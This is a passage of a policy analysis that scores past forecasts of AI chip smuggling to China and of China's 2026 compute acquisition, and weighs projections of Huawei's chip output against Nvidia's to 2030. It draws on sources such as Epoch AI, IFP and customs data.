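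The evidence against Megaspeed is weaker. This Singaporean company bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, for $4.6 billion or more. It rented chips to Chinese customers, which is generally legal. It has a web of owners who may have ties to China, according to C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit trade. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it found about 86,000 chips and could not locate the other 50,000.

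Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it did not say how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Epoch AI published its estimate before Nvidia announced the new count, and assumed that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 chips went to China. If none did, the result of the rough calculation above falls from 610,000 to about 435,000 H100e.

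A report in The Information points the other way. According to Grunewald, it cites two people who know a Megaspeed executive and say she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is more than the total in Epoch AI's list of cases, though the list may already include some of them.

### Scoring the forecast

Grunewald and Aird forecast the number of smuggled chips, so their forecast should be compared with chip counts rather than H100 equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that 280,000 chips were smuggled in 2025, with a 90% interval of 110,000 to 751,000, and converts ChinaTalk's figure for that year to 216,000 chips. Grunewald and Aird's forecast followed a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), so it implies a probability for any outcome.

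| Chips smuggled in 2025 | Number | Outcome ÷ forecast | Chance the forecast gave to at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of Epoch AI's interval | 110,000 | 20 | 5% |
| ChinaTalk's median | 216,000 | 39 | 2% |
| Epoch AI's median | 280,000 | 51 | 1.6% |
| Top of Epoch AI's interval | 751,000 | 137 | 0.4% |

The median forecast was far too low by any of these figures. It is less clear whether the true number fell within the forecast interval, which ended at 200,000, because Epoch AI's interval begins well below that. If Epoch AI's uncertainty is also roughly lognormal, there is about a 70% chance that the true number was above 200,000.

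The event given a 20% chance almost certainly happened, since even the bottom of Epoch AI's interval is more than four times the threshold of 25,000 chips. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in over $1 billion of chips between April and July 2025. Epoch AI converts this into about 24,000 chips, which would nearly reach the threshold in one quarter of the year. The Brier score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, which on its own is weak evidence of the forecast's quality. An outcome to which the forecast gave a chance of less than 2% is stronger evidence that something was wrong with it.

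A companion forecast did better. Grunewald and Fist recall that in October 2023 they gave a 50% chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024 if smugglers made a concerted effort. Their own later estimate for that year is 11 times as high, and Epoch AI's is 14 times as high. Grunewald helped produce medians of 12,500 for 2024 and 5,500 for 2025 in the same month, even though both papers expected smuggling to grow, so the exact medians evidently did not mean much.

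Grunewald and Aird were probably right about detection. They gave a 70% chance that BIS would suspect large-scale smuggling within a year of the volume passing 25,000 chips. The later estimates suggest that the volume passed that threshold in 2024. By March 2025 the United States was asking Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country, according to Fortune (2025).

### Do the conditions excuse the miss?

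The forecast was conditional on there being no new countermeasures, but in 2025 Malaysia, under American pressure, began requiring permits for shipments of US AI chips. A strict scorer could therefore void the forecast. However, such measures should have reduced smuggling, so without them the forecast, which was already far too low, would probably have missed by even more.

The condition about China-linked actors is harder to judge. No public evidence shows that the Chinese state organised the trade. According to the companion paper, CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), the smugglers in 2023 seemed to be mostly independent entrepreneurs. But selling controlled chips is legal inside China, which arguably amounts to the tacit backing Grunewald and Aird had in mind. If it does not, private traders smuggled about fifty times as many chips as Grunewald and Aird thought a deliberate,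 state-backed effort would manage.

A better defence of the median forecast is that the estimates used to judge it may be too high. The three estimates are not independent, because Epoch AI based its resale model on Grunewald and Fist's method and ChinaTalk started from their number. Grunewald and Fist were also arguing for more spending on enforcement, which a high estimate supports. Still, the estimates would have to be far too high for the median forecast to be about right. The Financial Times reported 24,000 chips for a few months of 2025, already more than four times the forecast for the whole year, with no adjustment for undetected smuggling.

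### What the trade records add

Customs data provide a check that does not depend on vendor counts or an assumed detection rate. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Epoch AI, September 2026). Smuggling would produce this gap, because an exporter in Malaysia has to hide the shipment, while an importer in China has much less reason to.

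The gap is $3.2 billion, enough to buy between 100,000 and 130,000 chips at the $25,000 to $31,000 per chip implied by Epoch AI's figures for known cases. Epoch AI's median estimate for the two years is 466,000 chips by all routes, so Malaysia would account for about a quarter of them, which is plausible for one of the main transit countries.

The gap does not prove that smugglers moved that many chips, because two countries' records can differ for innocent reasons. For example, when goods pass through a third place, each customs office may record a different trading partner. Some of the servers may also have contained no controlled chips. But if even half of the gap consists of smuggled AI servers, smugglers moved at least 50,000 chips along this one route in two years, several times what Grunewald and Aird expected from all routes in 2025.

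Seizures have been small in comparison. In October 2026 Malaysia announced that it had intercepted $12.2 million of servers falsely declared as electrical components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). That is less than 1% of the average yearly gap.

### What the forecasters missed

Grunewald and Aird correctly predicted that smugglers would use shell companies, front cloud providers and false labels, all of which appear in later cases. Singapore has charged the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in Southeast Asia, with running a smuggling operation, and he has pleaded not guilty. Grunewald and Aird's list of ten likely transit countries included Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. In November 2026 BIS required licences for chip shipments to those four and Brazil, according to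 WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*.

Their main mistake was to underestimate how much one buyer could order without being stopped. They assumed that a shell company would buy 100 chips a year. For a front cloud provider they assumed 8,000 a year and at most about 60,000, because they expected fronts to avoid orders large enough to make the news. The Bangkok firm in the Supermicro case allegedly received about 80,000. In a case that Grunewald and Fist describe, a Chinese company used a Malaysian shell to buy about 2,400 H100s for $120 million. A broker set up a website for the shell and rented data-centre space to hold the chips for a few weeks, in case Nvidia's staff inspected them.

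The growth of the chip market doesn't explain the error. Grunewald and Aird already expected Nvidia to keep raising production and assumed it would make 5 million of its latest chips in 2025. Their median forecast implied that smugglers would divert about 0.1% of these. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling is nearly 6% of the same total.

Profits were also larger than the forecast allowed for. It estimated that smuggling would add about 25% to the cost of a chip through shell companies and 3% through fronts, if smugglers charged only enough to break even. According to Epoch AI, resale prices could reach one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, although Grunewald and Fist found smaller mark-ups in 2024. One broker bought 4,800 chips for $180 million and sold them for about $230 million. The $50 million difference is close to the $55 million BIS had for all its export enforcement in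 2024, when the agency had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

Each new American ban gave Chinese buyers more reason to smuggle. Grunewald and Aird published their forecast on 4 October 2023, when Chinese companies could still buy the A800 and H800. They expected almost no smuggling if Nvidia could supply enough of these chips, but wrote that stricter US rules could increase it. Two weeks later BIS announced a ban on both chips. The forecast in the companion paper, published a week after the announcement, was still thousands to tens of thousands of smuggled chips a year.

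The ban is a weaker excuse than it seems, because the forecast was meant to estimate how many chips smugglers could get if they tried hard, and the ban mainly affected how many they wanted. The ban does help explain why the growth came so soon, since the forecast was for large-scale smuggling to begin only with Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The H20 ban of April 2025 had a similar effect. Smugglers reportedly brought in $1 billion of chips over the next three months, or about 44,000 H100e by Epoch AI's conversion. Before the ban, China had been buying roughly 48,000 H100e of H20s every three months. On paper, smuggled chips made up for nearly all the arithmetic speed that the ban took away, although some of them would have arrived anyway. Demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when the US allowed H20 sales again in July, but Epoch AI could not tell whether it recovered after China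 restricted H20 imports.

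## How are the forecasts for 2026 turning out?

China has probably acquired about as much AI compute in 2026 as Erich Grunewald forecast early in the year, but far more of it came from Huawei and far less from Nvidia than he expected. Washington licensed the Nvidia chips, but Beijing then kept most of them out. Every score here is interim, because the year has a few weeks left and most of the outcomes are estimates that analysts made before it was over.

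### The forecast of 320,000 B300-equivalents

Grunewald expected China to acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents (B300e) in 2026, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. The B300 is Nvidia's flagship Blackwell chip. About 60% would be legally imported Nvidia H200s and 25% Huawei Ascends made in China. The rest would be smuggled chips, plus Ascends that foreign factories made for Huawei through intermediaries. He left out rented chips because their Chinese users don't own them. For comparison, the campus Oracle is building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, will hold over 300,000 B300e.

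Most figures for the outcome are in H100e, so a forecast's score depends on how many H100s a B300 counts as. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) uses total processing performance, the measure in the US export rules. It gives 15,800 for the H100 and implies 60,000 for the B300, a ratio of 3.8. But the B300 reaches 60,000 only with 4-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, which ChinaTalk uses for its conversions, it is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

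An H200 counts as one H100, so Grunewald expected about 730,000 H200s if a B300 counts as 3.8 H100s, or 480,000 if it counts as 2.5. He probably had a ratio near 3.8 in mind. He wrote that 320,000 B300e could train about six models of Grok 4's size at once, or about 53,000 B300e each. That is 200,000 H100s at a ratio of 3.8, close to the 184,000 that a 90-day run of that size would need, but only 133,000 at 2.5.

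### How many H200s arrived?

Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that H200 deliveries were still minimal in mid-July, even including Hong Kong. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by August. Grunewald's later estimate for the mainland is about 40,000, roughly a twentieth of his forecast.

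Nvidia's revenue provides a check on how many chips it has sold to China. Its first H200 shipments there made up less than 1% of $89 billion in quarterly data-centre revenue, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026). In the following quarter, which ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H100's generation, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). These sales therefore total between $2.4 billion and $3.3 billion. IFP cites a 2025 price of $40,000 to $55,000 per H200 card, which implies 44,000 to 82,000 chips. Even at $20,000 each, Nvidia would have sold at most 165,000.

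These totals are very hard to reconcile with the 600,000 H200s said to be waiting in Hong Kong. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) attributes that number to two unnamed people. If Nvidia had sold all of them, plus the 40,000 in the mainland, for $3.3 billion, the price would have been about $5,000 a chip. Perhaps Nvidia's figure excludes chips sold to server makers in other countries, or the sources counted orders as well as deliveries. Until someone explains the difference, the 600,000 figure is much less reliable than the $2.4 billion figure.

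Chips in Hong Kong count as "acquired" under Grunewald's ownership rule if Chinese companies have paid for them. But Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that Hong Kong cannot power them, so they hardly count as usable compute.

### The interim score

The table compares the forecast with later estimates, rounded to the nearest 10,000 B300e. The Ascend row uses Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000 H100e for the whole year. For smuggling, the table uses ChinaTalk's 2025 estimate of 312,000 H100e, on the assumption that the amount was the same in 2026.

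| Source of chips | Forecast | Outcome if a B300 = 3.8 H100s | Outcome if a B300 = 2.5 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s in mainland China | 190,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Huawei Ascends | 80,000 | 230,000 | 350,000 |
| Smuggled chips and Ascends made abroad | 50,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Total | 320,000 | 320,000 | 490,000 |
| Total with 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong | – | 480,000 | 730,000 |

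If a B300 is worth 3.8 H100s, the total matches the forecast exactly, but only by luck, because the errors cancel out. The H200 forecast was about 180,000 B300e too high, and the forecasts for the other sources were too low by about the same amount combined. The total would no longer match if smuggling had doubled since 2025. Three of the four totals fall within the forecast interval. The exception is the total that includes Hong Kong's chips and counts a B300 as 2.5 H100s.

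The Ascend row is uncertain partly because many Ascends contain processor dies from Taiwan, and some of those may belong in the row below under Grunewald's definitions. The total would also fall by about 20,000 B300e, at the 3.8 ratio, if half of the 320,000 Ascend 950DTs due in the last quarter were delayed until 2027.

### The Institute for Progress scenarios

In October 2025 IFP made several forecasts for 2026, each for a different policy. The US government was considering letting Nvidia sell China the B30A, a planned chip with half the B300's processors and memory at about half the price. IFP calculated how much new compute the United States would gain for every unit China gained.

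| Policy and sales in 2026 | US gain ÷ China's gain |
|---|---|
| Full ban, no smuggling | 31 |
| Full ban, with 4% of US-designed chips smuggled | 11.2 to 11.7 |
| B30A allowed, and China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| B30A allowed, and China buys 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Other US chipmakers sell to China as well | 0.9 to 1.6 |

The lower number in each range applies if factories cannot expand, so that every chip sold to China is one fewer for other customers.

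IFP expected American companies to design 6.89 million B300e of chips in 2026 and three-quarters of them, 5.17 million, to stay in the United States. That is 31 times the 167,000 it expected Chinese companies to produce. If 4% of the American-designed chips were smuggled to China, the Chinese total would rise by 276,000 and the ratio would fall to 11.7. IFP got the 4% from Grunewald and Fist's estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips in 2024, so all the doubts about that estimate apply to the 4% too.

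Later estimates can replace IFP's inputs:

1. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100e in 2026. If Nvidia has 63% of the American total, as IFP assumed, the total is 36.5 million, and three-quarters of that is 27.4 million.
2. Huawei's 880,000 H100e, plus IFP's allowance of half as much again for other Chinese designers, comes to 1.32 million.
3. Adding 312,000 smuggled H100e and the 40,000 H200s in the mainland gives 1.67 million.
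4. Dividing 27.4 million by 1.67 million gives a ratio of about 16. If the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong count as China's, the ratio is about 12.

This is nearest to the scenario of a ban with smuggling, although there was no ban on the H200 after January. IFP's figure for that scenario was about right or somewhat low. IFP's totals count Nvidia's newest chips at their 4-bit speed, which Epoch AI's mostly don't, so the American lead would be larger than 16 on IFP's scale.

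Without smuggling or imports, the updated figures give a US-to-China ratio of 21 instead of IFP's 31. The ratio is lower because IFP's figure for China was too low by a factor of 2, and its figure for the United States by a factor of 1.4.

Huawei accounts for most of the error in the forecast for China. IFP had two forecasts of Huawei's 2026 output, 62,000 B300e from SemiAnalysis and 160,000 from Bloomberg, and wrote that output would stay "relatively stagnant" at 1–2% of the American total. Epoch AI's later estimate converts to about 230,000 B300e, above both forecasts. That is about 2.4% of the updated American total, still close to IFP's range because American companies also produced more than IFP expected.

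### Did the gap between models widen?

IFP argued that the United States could use a strong lead in compute to train more powerful models and so extend its lead in capability. Amodei made a similar case in early 2025. The lead in compute has held up on every count above, but the prediction of a wider capability gap has so far been wrong for 2026. Judging by open-weight models, the average lag was about four months in early 2026, down from seven, and the gap in index points was about the same as before.

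This was an imperfect test, though. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which are banned from export to China. An export lawyer it quotes says the training may have happened in data centres outside China. A count of chips that China acquired excludes that compute, so the ratio of 12 to 16 overstates the American lead in chips that developers could use. In addition, a shortage of H200s in the second half of 2026 would mainly affect models released in 2027.

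### How much of the error came from policy?

Four government decisions since April 2025 have changed how many Nvidia chips China could get:

| Decision | Chips at stake | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on the H20, April 2025 | About 48,000 H100e a quarter | No H20s shipped to Chinese customers from May to July 2025 |
| US promise of H20 licences, July 2025 | Up to $5 billion in one quarter, or about 60,000 H100e | Washington issued some licences, but Nvidia had shipped nothing under them by late August |
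| US approval of the H200, December 2025, with licensing from January | Up to 1 million H100e | First deliveries in mid-2026 |
| Chinese limits on H200 imports, 2026 | As many as 600,000 H100e | About 40,000 in the mainland |

According to Fortune (2025), the $5 billion was Nvidia's estimate of what it could sell if politics allowed. That equals about 417,000 H20s at roughly $12,000 each. Nvidia had told investors that a few Chinese customers held licences and that US officials expected 15% of the revenue, according to a call transcript published by AlphaStreet. But Chinese regulators then barred purchases of the H20, so Washington's reversal brought in far fewer chips than its announcement suggested.

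The ceiling of 1 million H200s is based on reports that Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies and that ByteDance and Tencent were cleared to buy up to 100,000 chips each. It assumes the other eight had the same limit. In that case, the ten companies could have bought more compute than Huawei will make all year.

Policy decisions mostly affected more compute than technical uncertainty did. SemiAnalysis's and Bloomberg's forecasts of Huawei's output in 2026 differed by 98,000 B300e, or about 370,000 H100e. The two firms disagreed about how well Chinese factories could make processors and how much memory they could find. The H200 approval put almost three times that much compute at stake, and the Chinese limits held back more than one and a half times as much, if the Hong Kong figure is right. The H20 decisions had a smaller effect, as a full year without H20s reduced China's supply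 by about 190,000 H100e, about half the difference between the Huawei forecasts.

Policy doesn't explain all of Grunewald's error either. His Ascend forecast missed by almost as many chips as his H200 forecast, though it was off by a factor of three rather than 18. Part of the Ascend error also comes from policy, since the supply of memory depended on how much Huawei had stockpiled before the US ban and how much it could smuggle afterwards.

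Even Nvidia could not predict its sales to China a few weeks ahead. In August 2026 it forecast total revenue of $108 billion for the next quarter, plus or minus 2%, assuming no revenue from data-centre computing in China. Revenue came to $115.8 billion, 7% above the forecast, including $2.4 billion from licensed sales to China. Nvidia was probably being careful with investors, and leaving revenue out of a forecast is not the same as predicting zero. But it chose not to estimate sales that depended on two governments, even though it knew its own orders, stock and licences.

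Nvidia gave no reason when it stopped the sales in November. Huang, who had lobbied for them, had resigned as chief executive the week before. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) described the new management as clearly more cautious about business in China. Almost no forecast from the start of the year could have included a change of chief executive at Nvidia.

### One number for each policy

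Suppose a forecaster in January thought it equally likely that China would import 730,000 H200s and that it would import 40,000. A single blended forecast would be the average:

0.5 × 730,000 + 0.5 × 40,000 = 385,000

If the odds are right, this number has the lowest expected squared error of any single forecast, but it describes an outcome the forecaster does not expect. If China imports 40,000, the total will be about a tenth of the forecast, and nobody will be able to tell whether the forecaster misjudged the policy or the chips.

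A conditional forecast separates the two, because the forecaster states both import figures and the 50% probability. When China imports 40,000, the figure for that case is correct, and the probability gets a Brier score of 0.25. A critic who thinks the probability was unreasonable can still use the import figures.

IFP's scenarios gave ratios of 11.7 for the ban with smuggling and 4.0 for the smallest B30A sales. A forecaster who thought the two equally likely might have averaged the ratios to get 7.9, or averaged China's compute in the two cases and then divided to get 6.0. Both results are well below the interim estimate of 12 to 16. IFP's own figure for the ban, 11.7, came closest because B30A sales had no influence on it.

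A long list of scenarios is hard to prove wrong. IFP's nine range from a 31-fold American lead to a small Chinese lead, and few plausible outcomes would have fallen outside that range. IFP also attached no probabilities to them. None of the nine had Washington allowing sales of the H200, or Beijing refusing chips that Washington had allowed. The nearest scenario fitted only because a Chinese refusal had much the same effect as an American ban.

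Grunewald's forecast falls between the two types. It gives one total, but its breakdown by source shows errors that can't be seen in the total. Without H200 imports, his total would have been 130,000 B300e, below the bottom of his interval. So a year in which Beijing refused most H200s was unlikely to fall within his interval unless something else made up the loss, which it did.

### Why forecasters left out Beijing

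Legal imports need permission from both Washington and Beijing. If a forecaster gives Washington a 60% chance of allowing sales and Beijing a 60% chance of accepting them, and the two decisions are independent, the forecaster should put the probability of large imports at only 36%. Ignoring Beijing's decision would raise the estimate to 60%.

Most early forecasts left it out. Allen, Sheehan and SemiAnalysis made their predictions conditional on American and allied rules. Forecasters who mentioned the Chinese government expected it to want more compute. Aschenbrenner assumed that China's leaders would make advanced AI a priority, and Grunewald and Aird assumed that the state would at least tolerate smuggling.

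Chinese companies and the Chinese state have different interests in buying Nvidia's chips. A company that buys an H200 gets computing power at once, while the state also cares whether Huawei will have customers in five years. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better chips from Nvidia. Until mid-2025 it was reasonable to assume that the state wanted what the companies wanted, because the companies were buying nearly every chip Nvidia could legally sell them and paying smugglers a premium for others.

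Much of the forecasting also came from people advising Washington, who focused on American policy and treated China's response as secondary. IFP was an exception, because it considered the Chinese restrictions directly. It thought they would probably be short-lived or reduced in scope, since Chinese factories could not meet local demand, and suggested that Beijing might be using them to bargain for the B30A. More than a year later, the restrictions were still in force and covered the H200 too. IFP had made its prediction conditional on Beijing not wanting to fall further behind, so the prediction may not strictly have failed, but as an unconditional forecast for 2026 it looks wrong. IFP underestimated Huawei's output and gave little weight to the chips that Chinese companies could rent abroad, both of which made the restrictions easier to bear.

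Chinese policy is also harder to observe than US policy. BIS publishes its rules, and its officials testify to Congress. Outsiders learned from two people who spoke to the Financial Times that Chinese regulators wanted companies to keep their H200s outside the mainland. In the United States, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had been pressing his staff to approve sales faster. A forecaster who followed only US policy in 2026 would have expected far more H200s to reach China than did.

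## How far can projections for 2030 be trusted?

Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. The projected gap in computing power is larger than almost every error in the forecasts made since 2022, so it is fairly safe to conclude that Huawei will still be behind in 2030. The exact size of that gap is much less certain, as is how good Chinese models will be by then.

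### Epoch AI's projection for Huawei

Epoch AI projects chip speed and chip numbers separately. For speed, it compares Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans. Nvidia's best chip is nearly seven times as fast as Huawei's in 2026, and Epoch AI expects it to be about 17.5 times as fast in 2027. The first Huawei Ascend chip that should come close to Nvidia's late-2024 B200 is due in late 2028.

Epoch AI assumes SMIC will not get past a 5-nanometre-class process this decade, because China's own advanced lithography machines will probably not be ready before 2030. Metaculus forecasters are more optimistic, giving China a 75% chance of 3-nanometre production by the end of 2029.

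The number of chips depends mainly on HBM. Epoch AI assumes that the Chinese memory maker CXMT will raise its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028, and that Huawei will get about two-thirds of the output. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei could then make about 1 million H100e of chips in 2028, while Nvidia would make nearly 100 million.

Two ratios multiply to give the gap between the companies:

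| Year | Nvidia's usable HBM ÷ Huawei's | Nvidia's compute per gigabyte ÷ Huawei's | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 | 2.7 | About 200 |
| 2028 | 11 | 9 | About 100 |

More memory would therefore help Huawei less in 2028 than today. Epoch AI tests this with an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM as it gets from Chinese factories. That would cost more than $40 billion, and Huawei's output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

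Epoch AI gives only a rough, optimistic calculation for 2030. If Chinese companies expanded their HBM production 18-fold from the end of 2026, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e a year. That is 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, so Huawei would be far behind even if Nvidia's production didn't grow between 2028 and 2030. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), a summary of the same research, says Huawei will "almost certainly not" catch up by 2030.

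The 1% figure for 2028 is best read as a low estimate of Huawei's total output, because it leaves out chips with other kinds of memory. Counted the same way, Huawei's share in 2026 would be about 0.5%, but Epoch AI's full estimate for that year is 3.8%, mainly because it includes chips with stockpiled foreign memory and the 950PR. The stockpile should run out this year, and Huawei's plans include no later chips like the 950PR, but the company could change those plans if HBM stayed scarce.

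### Other projections to 2027 and beyond

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, made a similar comparison. In its "aggressive" case, Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, giving it 4% of Nvidia's computing power in the first year and 2% in the second. With half as many chips, the shares would be under 3% and then 1%. Epoch AI's later estimate for 2026, 3.8%, falls between the two cases.

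*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), part of the AI 2027 scenario, covers whole countries. It projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow from 10 million H100e in early 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027, with China's share steady at about 12%. It put the world total at the end of 2025 at 18 million H100e, close to Epoch AI's later estimate of 20 million.

Dean projected a world stock of 40 million H100e at the end of 2026, which looks too low. American companies are on course to add roughly 36.5 million H100e this year, which would bring the stock to about 57 million. His 12% share for China looks too high. IFP's October estimate implies that China had about 3.6 million H100e, excluding rented chips, or about 6% of 57 million. The customs-based count puts China's share at 10%, so Dean's figure was too high by a factor of 1.2 to 2.

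Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, the technical part of a scenario about European AI policy, is the newest projection of this kind. It measures compute by the electrical power of data centres and projects that China's share will rise from about 11% now to about 15% in 2031. Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work, so China's current share is 11.5% in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100 equivalents. If that ratio held, 15% of the power in 2031 would be 6–7% of the computing capacity.

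An earlier draft of the Europe 2031 forecast cites updated figures from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, that put China's share at close to 16% of 300 gigawatts by 2030, or nearly 48 gigawatts for AI alone. Rystad Energy's *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030* covers Chinese data centres of every kind, so AI would need up to four-fifths of that total. This is possible, but it suggests that the AI Futures Project's figure is too high, Rystad's is too low, or the two measure power differently.

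The Chinese government aims to have 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity by 2030, according to Hart (2026), *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*. An exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second, so the target equals about 10 million H100e if it refers to 16-bit arithmetic. That capacity would be built up over many years, but Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce ten times as much in 2028 alone.

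China could well reach its 2030 target of 9,800 exaflops early. Official capacity was 2,185 exaflops in June 2026, up 177% in a year, according to ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026). At that pace, China would pass the target around the end of 2027. An earlier projection for the same quantity has already proved too cautious. The research firm IDC expected 2,782 exaflops by 2028, according to Tao's *China's AI compute centers* (2025), but the official figure was already above 2,450 by July 2026.

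Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering projects a much higher share, with China going from 21% of the world's computing capacity now to 30% by 2030, according to *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. His figures seem to cover computing in general, so they do not contradict a much lower share of AI chips.

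| Source | Quantity | Date | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Huawei's yearly output ÷ Nvidia's, Chinese HBM only | 2028 | 1% |
| Epoch AI | The same, with ten times as much smuggled HBM | 2028 | 11% |
| Epoch AI | Huawei's output in 2030 ÷ Nvidia's in 2028, optimistic case | 2030 | 12–18% |
| McGuire | Huawei's yearly output ÷ Nvidia's | 2027 | 1–2% |
| Dean | China's share of the world's AI compute, in H100e | End of 2027 | About 12% |
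| Europe 2031 | China's share of the world's AI compute, in gigawatts | 2031 | About 15% |
| Hart, on the official target | China's stock | 2030 | About 10 million H100e |
| Li, quoting Wu | China's share of all computing capacity | 2030 | 30% |

### How China could catch up

Processor dies are no longer China's main problem. Patel and colleagues calculate that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. Memory may also improve faster than Epoch AI assumes. Epoch AI puts Chinese HBM two generations behind, but Futurum's *Escape Velocity* describes the gap as "one cycle, not one decade". It has CXMT shipping the equivalent of HBM3E this year, which SK Hynix sold in volume in 2024.

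Huawei has also sped up its plans. Somala and Bye report that it now aims for a sevenfold gain in speed over two generations of Ascend, compared with the fourfold gain in Epoch AI's full report. From 2030 it plans to stack processor dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding, to fit more transistors into the same area without better lithography. Export controls don't cover most of the machines that bond the dies. But both dies in a stack have to work. If 12% of very large dies work and Huawei can't test them before bonding, only about 1% of two-die stacks will work.

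A shortage of money or electricity is unlikely to stop China from expanding its AI compute. *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a $295 billion plan for a national computing network that would run mostly on Chinese chips. Huawei plans to connect 8,192 of its Ascend chips in a single system to make up for their being weaker. Chinese developers who have to use Ascends will find faults in Huawei's software, which should help the company fix them.

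By a rough calculation, Chinese output could reach 32 to 47 million H100e by 2030, a third to a half of what Nvidia is expected to produce in 2028. Epoch AI's optimistic figure for Huawei is 12 to 18 million. If the faster chip plans raised that by a factor of 7/4, Huawei would make 21 to 32 million, and adding half as much again for other Chinese designers gives the total. The factor of 7/4 is generous, because part of the speed gain applies only to low-precision arithmetic, which H100e doesn't count. China could get close to the United States by 2030 only if American production also stalled or China could buy American chips freely.

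China's prospects are better after 2030. In *Why America Wins*, AI Futures Project expects significant Chinese chip production in the early 2030s if enforcement stays mediocre, and perhaps not until the late 2030s if it becomes strict. It agrees that China will be in a strong position if the decisive progress in AI comes in the 2030s.

Extrapolating China's past progress is risky. In July 2025 Blablová and Rahman found that the memory bandwidth of Chinese chips had grown by 24% a year, compared with 13% for other chips. They wrote that Chinese chips could catch up by the next generation if this continued, but warned that the HBM ban might prevent it. The gap has instead widened. Nvidia's B200 had 2.5 times the bandwidth of Huawei's best chip at the time, and in the next generation Nvidia's Rubin has 5.5 times the bandwidth of Huawei's Ascend 950DT.

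### Testing the projections against past errors

The US Commerce Department's 2025 forecast of Ascend production was too low by a factor of about 4, and the 2023 smuggling forecast was too low by a factor of about 50. A simple test of a conclusion about 2030 is whether it would still hold with errors of that size. For example, Huawei's 2026 output is estimated at about 4% of Nvidia's, so that estimate would have to be too low by a factor of about 25 for the two companies' output to be equal.

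| Conclusion | Projection or estimate | Error needed to overturn it | After a fourfold error in China's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei makes less compute than Nvidia in 2026 | 3.8% | 26 times | 15% |
| The same in 2028, with Chinese HBM only | 1% | 100 times | 4% |
| The same in 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM | 11% | 9 times | 44% |
| Huawei makes less in 2030 than Nvidia does in 2028 | 12–18% | 6 to 8 times | 48–72% |
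| The US had more compute than China at the end of 2025 | 7 to 9 times as much | 7 to 9 times | About twice as much |
| The US has more AI data-centre power than China in 2031 | 4.6 times as much | 4.6 times | 1.2 times as much |

A fourfold error would not change any of the conclusions about who is ahead, though it would come close to reversing the last one. The sizes of the gaps would change substantially, with a US lead of seven to nine times shrinking to about two.

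The fiftyfold error came from smuggling, so it should apply only to smuggled supply. Epoch AI expects smuggled memory to go into 80,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026. If the true number were fifty times as high, Huawei would make 4 million, worth about 2 million H100e. Its total would rise from 880,000 to about 2.9 million H100e, or 12% of Nvidia's output. Even if Huawei's other production were four times the estimate, its total would be only 23% of Nvidia's.

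A fiftyfold error in the number of smuggled Nvidia chips can't happen again, because fifty times Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 would be 14 million chips, about three times as many as Nvidia sold that year.

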